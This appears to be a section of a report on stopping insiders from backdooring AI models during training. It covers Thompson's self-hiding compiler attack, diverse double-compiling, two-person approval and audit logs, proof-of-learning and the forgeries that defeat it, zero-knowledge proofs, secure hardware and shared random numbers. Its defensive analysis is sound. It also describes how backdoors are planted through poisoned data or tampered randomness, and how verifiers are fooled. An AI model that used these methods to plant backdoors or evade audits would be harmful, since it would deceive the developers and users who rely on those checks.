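The proof that no defence can stop a fully informed insider assumes that the insider controls everything the defender relies on. An organisation can make that assumption false by keeping some data, code, hardware or people out of any one person's reach, and the proof then no longer applies to its insiders. Programmers met a similar problem decades ago with compilers, the programs that turn source code into files a computer can run.

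### A compiler that hides its own corruption

The best-known example comes from Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The compiler for the C language was itself a C program, so each version compiled the next. Thompson corrupted it in four steps:

1. He changed the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that opened any account.
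2. He added a second change, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this source code and installed the executable as the official compiler.
4. He removed both changes from the source code.

Anyone who then read the source code of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler didn't help, because the installed version put both changes back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who run code they can't trust. Wheeler (2010) recounts in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

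Models can also pass on behaviour that leaves no visible trace, as Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers did.

### Checking one compiler with another

David Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), develops a way to detect Thompson's attack, which Henry Spencer had briefly proposed online in 1998. The defender needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler supposedly compiled itself, the method has three steps:

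1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the final file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The program from step 1 will not be the same file as the suspect compiler, because different compilers produce different code. For example, two compilers may turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into different files, but both files print 4. If the suspect compiler has no hidden changes, it and the program from step 1 should likewise behave identically, and so produce the same file from the same source code in step 2. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's changes, the file from step 2 lacks them and the comparison fails.

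The method works only if the second compiler doesn't corrupt the result in the same way as the first. The second compiler can be slow, faulty or even malicious in other respects. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to corrupt both compilers. Wheeler suggests making this harder by choosing a second compiler written by different programmers, or an old copy that predates the suspect one, and by running it on a different kind of computer.

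Using different programmers doesn't guarantee that their programs will fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that they studied accidental errors, whereas a compiler is very unlikely to acquire a self-copying attack by accident. His reply doesn't cover an attacker who can tamper with both compilers, so the defender needs some other reason to think nobody has.

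Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code. If Thompson had left his changes in the source code, the executable would have matched, so somebody still has to read the source code. They also have to read every version, because an attacker could add the changes to one release and remove them from the next.

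The method is strong because an attacker must corrupt two compilers separately. If a defender instead used the second compiler for everything, an attacker would only have to corrupt that one.

### Dividing control over training

A model developer can apply the same idea to people. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles that computer security still uses. One of them, separation of privilege, states that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Different people can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes.

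For training, this means a second person has to approve every change to the code or data. The approval should apply to a fingerprint of the exact files, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters them. The training computer should reject files with any other fingerprint. Otherwise an engineer could get approval for one version and run another. Saltzer and Schroeder also call for complete mediation, which means checking every access, including during maintenance and recovery. Without it, an insider can bypass the approval, as somebody did at xAI in May 2025.

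Separation of duties extends this from single changes to whole jobs. At the mail provider, one employee could collect the training messages, another maintain the training program, a third keep the test messages, and a fourth install the finished filter. The employee who collects messages can still poison them, but can't see or alter the correct labels the tester holds. The principle of least privilege limits each employee to the access the job requires. For example, an engineer who only needs to start training runs should not be able to edit the data.

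Signed records can show where data came from. Each supplier signs a fingerprint of the files it delivers, and the developer records which files went into each stage of training. An engineer who later alters a file can't produce a valid signature without the supplier's key. But a signature shows only who supplied the data and that nobody has changed it since, so a user who deliberately reports legitimate mail as spam can still put a valid signature on the false report.

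The developer also needs a log of these events that the trainer can't rewrite. Saltzer and Schroeder compare such records to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. They warn that a clever attacker can undo the damage to a computer system, including records of the attack stored inside it. To detect such changes, the developer can include in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous one, and regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation. If the trainer then changes an old entry, every later fingerprint changes too and no longer matches the outside copy. The log can't stop an attack, and it's no use if the trainer controls what goes into it.

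Developers can also divide control over the model itself. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, suggests combining several models trained on data from independent sources. If three of these models vote, an insider who controls one model's data can't decide the result when the other two agree. This fails if the sources overlap. Three teams that copy the same public web pages may all collect the same poisoned documents.

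### Three reviewers and one administrator

Suppose that a change needs approval from three reviewers and that each has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three are corrupt is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

Now suppose that one administrator can log in to all three accounts and also has a 5% chance of being corrupt. This person can supply all three approvals alone, so the chance of a corrupt approval rises to at least 5%, which is 400 times as high, even though the organisation still appears to have three reviewers. Even a 1% chance of a shared failure, such as a thief stealing all three passwords at once, would raise the risk to about 1 in 100.

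To find such an administrator, the organisation has to look beyond the list of people who can approve a change. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this problem with a user named O'Hara and a protected file. Even if O'Hara can't open the file, he may be able to change the list of people who can, or the list of people who can change that list, and so on. They also recommend sharing as few mechanisms as possible between users. A single login system for all three reviewers is a shared mechanism, so whoever runs it needs as much scrutiny as the reviewers do.

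Honest reviewers also make mistakes. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of being dishonest, and an honest reviewer misses a well-hidden attack 20% of the time, each reviewer will approve the attack with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. If three reviewers decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. The real chance may be higher, because a change subtle enough to fool one reviewer is more likely to fool the others.

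If all three people must approve, one corrupt person could also block every honest change, and the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is about 14%. If any two approvals are enough, it takes two corrupt people to approve a bad change or block a good one, and the chance of that is about 0.7%. The organisation has to decide whether it would be worse to approve a bad change or to block a good one.

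### Retraining the model independently

The closest equivalent of Wheeler's method would be for somebody else to train the model again from the same data and compare the results. A compiler can be made to produce exactly the same file every time, but training large models usually isn't so repeatable. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On a computer that keeps about 16 digits, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 is 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) is 0. Graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training, may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences build up over many steps.

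Repeating the whole run also costs about as much as the original. If the second team uses different software and hardware to make its result more independent, it will probably get a different model. An auditor can then compare only how the two models behave, and may miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces the computation needed to check a training run by repeating only parts of it. The trainer saves the model's parameters as checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next few steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, so the verifier accepts any difference below a fixed tolerance.

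An attacker can exploit this tolerance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed that someone with a finished model could forge a valid record using less computation than training takes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only under some settings, but designed a more reliable one that needed almost no computation. Their forgeries passed even when the verifier repeated every step. A stricter tolerance might catch such forgeries but could also reject honest records. Fang, Jia and colleagues tested image classifiers up to the size of ResNet-50. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how neural networks train.

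Fang and colleagues also fooled verifiers who saved time by repeating only the steps that changed the model most, because the attacker could predict those steps and make sure they were genuine. A verifier can avoid this by choosing steps at random after the trainer has handed over the record. If 250 steps are false and the verifier checks a random 5% of all steps, the chance of missing every false step is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 370,000. If only one step is false, the chance of missing it is 95%. The check must also be sensitive enough to detect a false step when the verifier picks one.

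In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) aim for a more sensitive check that an auditor can run during training. After each step, the trainer gives the auditor the new parameters and reports the data, settings and random numbers used. The auditor repeats the step for only the last layers of the model, which react strongly to poisoned data, and compares the results. Repeating the step this way can be up to three times as fast as the original training step.

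In tests that fine-tuned language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the check usually detected a trainer's false claim to have used clean data if at least 10% of the examples in the training step were poisoned. For one model, checking only the last layer raised this threshold to 50%, though checking a few more layers helped. The trainer and auditor also need identical hardware.

A 10% threshold is high for a backdoor. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged about 1,700 tokens each, so one would make up less than 0.2% of a million-token training step. Seddik and colleagues also point out that their check can't catch a trainer who truthfully reports the poisoned data, because the auditor then repeats the poisoned step and gets the same result.

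Proofs of training data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, are meant to let an auditor check whether a trainer used the data they declared. The auditor looks for signs of undeclared data in how the parameters and the loss change during training. Because models tend to memorise some of their training data, the auditor can also test whether the trainer left out any of the declared data. According to Seddik and colleagues, this method doesn't detect backdoors.

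If several organisations repeat the training on hardware that gives exactly repeatable results, a referee can settle disagreements without repeating the whole run. Suppose two organisations repeat a million steps and end up with different models. The referee compares their checkpoints from halfway through. If those match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. The referee keeps halving the range this way, and after about 20 comparisons has only one step to repeat. This works if at least one of the organisations is honest, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

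### Proving training with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the model. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and parameters but keeps them secret. It then trains the model and produces a proof that every calculation followed the declared rules.

Most of the calculations are multiplications of large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. The trainer and verifier treat the terms as values of a polynomial. In each round, the trainer sends a short formula for part of the sum, the verifier replies with a random number, and the problem halves in size. A sum of 2²⁰ terms, about a million, takes 20 rounds. If the trainer lied about the total, it has to keep sending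 false formulas, and a false formula goes undetected only if the verifier picks one of a few particular numbers. When the verifier picks from about 2⁶⁴ numbers and each formula is at most quadratic, the chance that a false sum passes all 20 rounds is at most 40 in 2⁶⁴.

For other calculations that don't reduce to sums so easily, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct answers. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine these methods in *zkLoRA* to prove that complete steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, were done correctly. They applied the method to models with up to 13 billion parameters.

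Proving is slow. Xia and colleagues report that this system takes two to four minutes to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds a step, the longest time they give, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 29 days, while the training would take about 40 minutes. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each step uses about 2.9 terabytes of processor memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the system handles one layer at a time.

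Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove each training step and combines the results into one proof for the whole run. A laptop can check the combined proof in about 0.2 seconds. The system also ties the proof to records of where the data came from and to rules about which data the trainer may use.

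Both systems prove only the training of the add-on. If an insider has already planted a backdoor in the original model, the proof will still be valid and the backdoor may remain. Training every parameter is much harder to prove. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. They consider current techniques impractical for proving the full training of a large language model.

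Liang and colleagues therefore have the trainer prove how the finished model performs rather than how it was trained. The trainer commits to the parameters before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the proof they measured took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. But this is still an ordinary test, so it will probably miss a backdoor that appears only with a secret trigger.

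Even a perfect proof of training doesn't show that the training data was clean. If 250 of the documents that the trainer committed to are poisoned, the trainer can follow every declared rule and prove it, and the model will still have the backdoor. Zero-knowledge proofs can help an auditor look for such documents. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a developer could calculate any function of its private data and prove that the answer is correct. An auditor could ask, for example, how many documents contain a particular phrase. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that combines such questions with a proof that the model came from that data, though the auditor still has to know what to ask.

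### Secure hardware and public random numbers

Attested hardware is an alternative to cryptographic proofs. A special processor makes a fingerprint of the program it is running and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can then check that the processor ran the approved training program. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor does the ordinary calculations and avoids most of the extra computation the proof would require.

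A customer who relies on a secure processor has to trust its manufacturer and design, as Xia and colleagues point out. Anyone who extracts the processor's key can sign false reports. Papernot warns that the hardware running a model can leak information through side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing. A valid report, like a cryptographic proof, also does not show whether the data was trustworthy.

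The random numbers used in training also need protection. An attacker can plant some undetectable backdoors by tampering with these numbers alone, and a dishonest trainer can repeat training with different random numbers until a backdoor works well. To prevent both, the developer can take all its random numbers from a public source, following a fixed rule. It must commit to the data and program before the source publishes the numbers. Otherwise the trainer could try thousands of small changes to the data and keep the one that works best with the known numbers.

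A group of organisations could create the public number together. Suppose three of them secretly choose the digits 3, 8 and 5. Each publishes a commitment to its digit, and once all the commitments are public, they reveal the digits and add them up. The total is 16, and its last digit, 6, becomes the random digit. If at least one organisation chose at random and kept its digit secret until the reveal, the others couldn't have predicted the result. However, the last to reveal can work out the result first and refuse to continue if it doesn't like it, so the group needs a rule that stops anyone from getting a new draw this way.

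Using public random numbers adds little computation to training, whatever the size of the model. But someone still has to verify that the trainer used them, by repeating the training, checking a proof or relying on secure hardware.

### What each scheme still has to trust

All these methods move trust from the trainer to somebody or something else.

| Method | What the defender must still trust |
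|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | Nobody has corrupted both compilers in the same way, and somebody has read the source code carefully |
| Signed data records | The suppliers are honest and have kept their keys secret |
| Two-person approval | The approvers don't collude, nobody controls both accounts, and an honest approver notices the attack |
| Separation of duties | The people in different jobs don't collude, and no administrator can take over their access |
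| Logs with outside copies | The program records events truthfully, and the outsider keeps the copies safe |
| Independent data sources | An attacker cannot reach most of the sources |
| Repeating training steps | The auditor is honest, the check is sensitive enough, and the reported data is clean |
| Repeated training with a referee | At least one of the organisations and the referee are honest, and the data is clean |
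| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography is secure, the checking program works, and the data and any original model are clean |
| Attested hardware | The manufacturer is honest, its keys are secret, the approved program is sound, and the data is clean |
| Public random numbers | At least one contributor is honest, and the trainer really used the numbers |

Whenever a model passes a check, someone outside the trainer's control must also compare its fingerprint with that of the model customers are using, to confirm that they are the same model.
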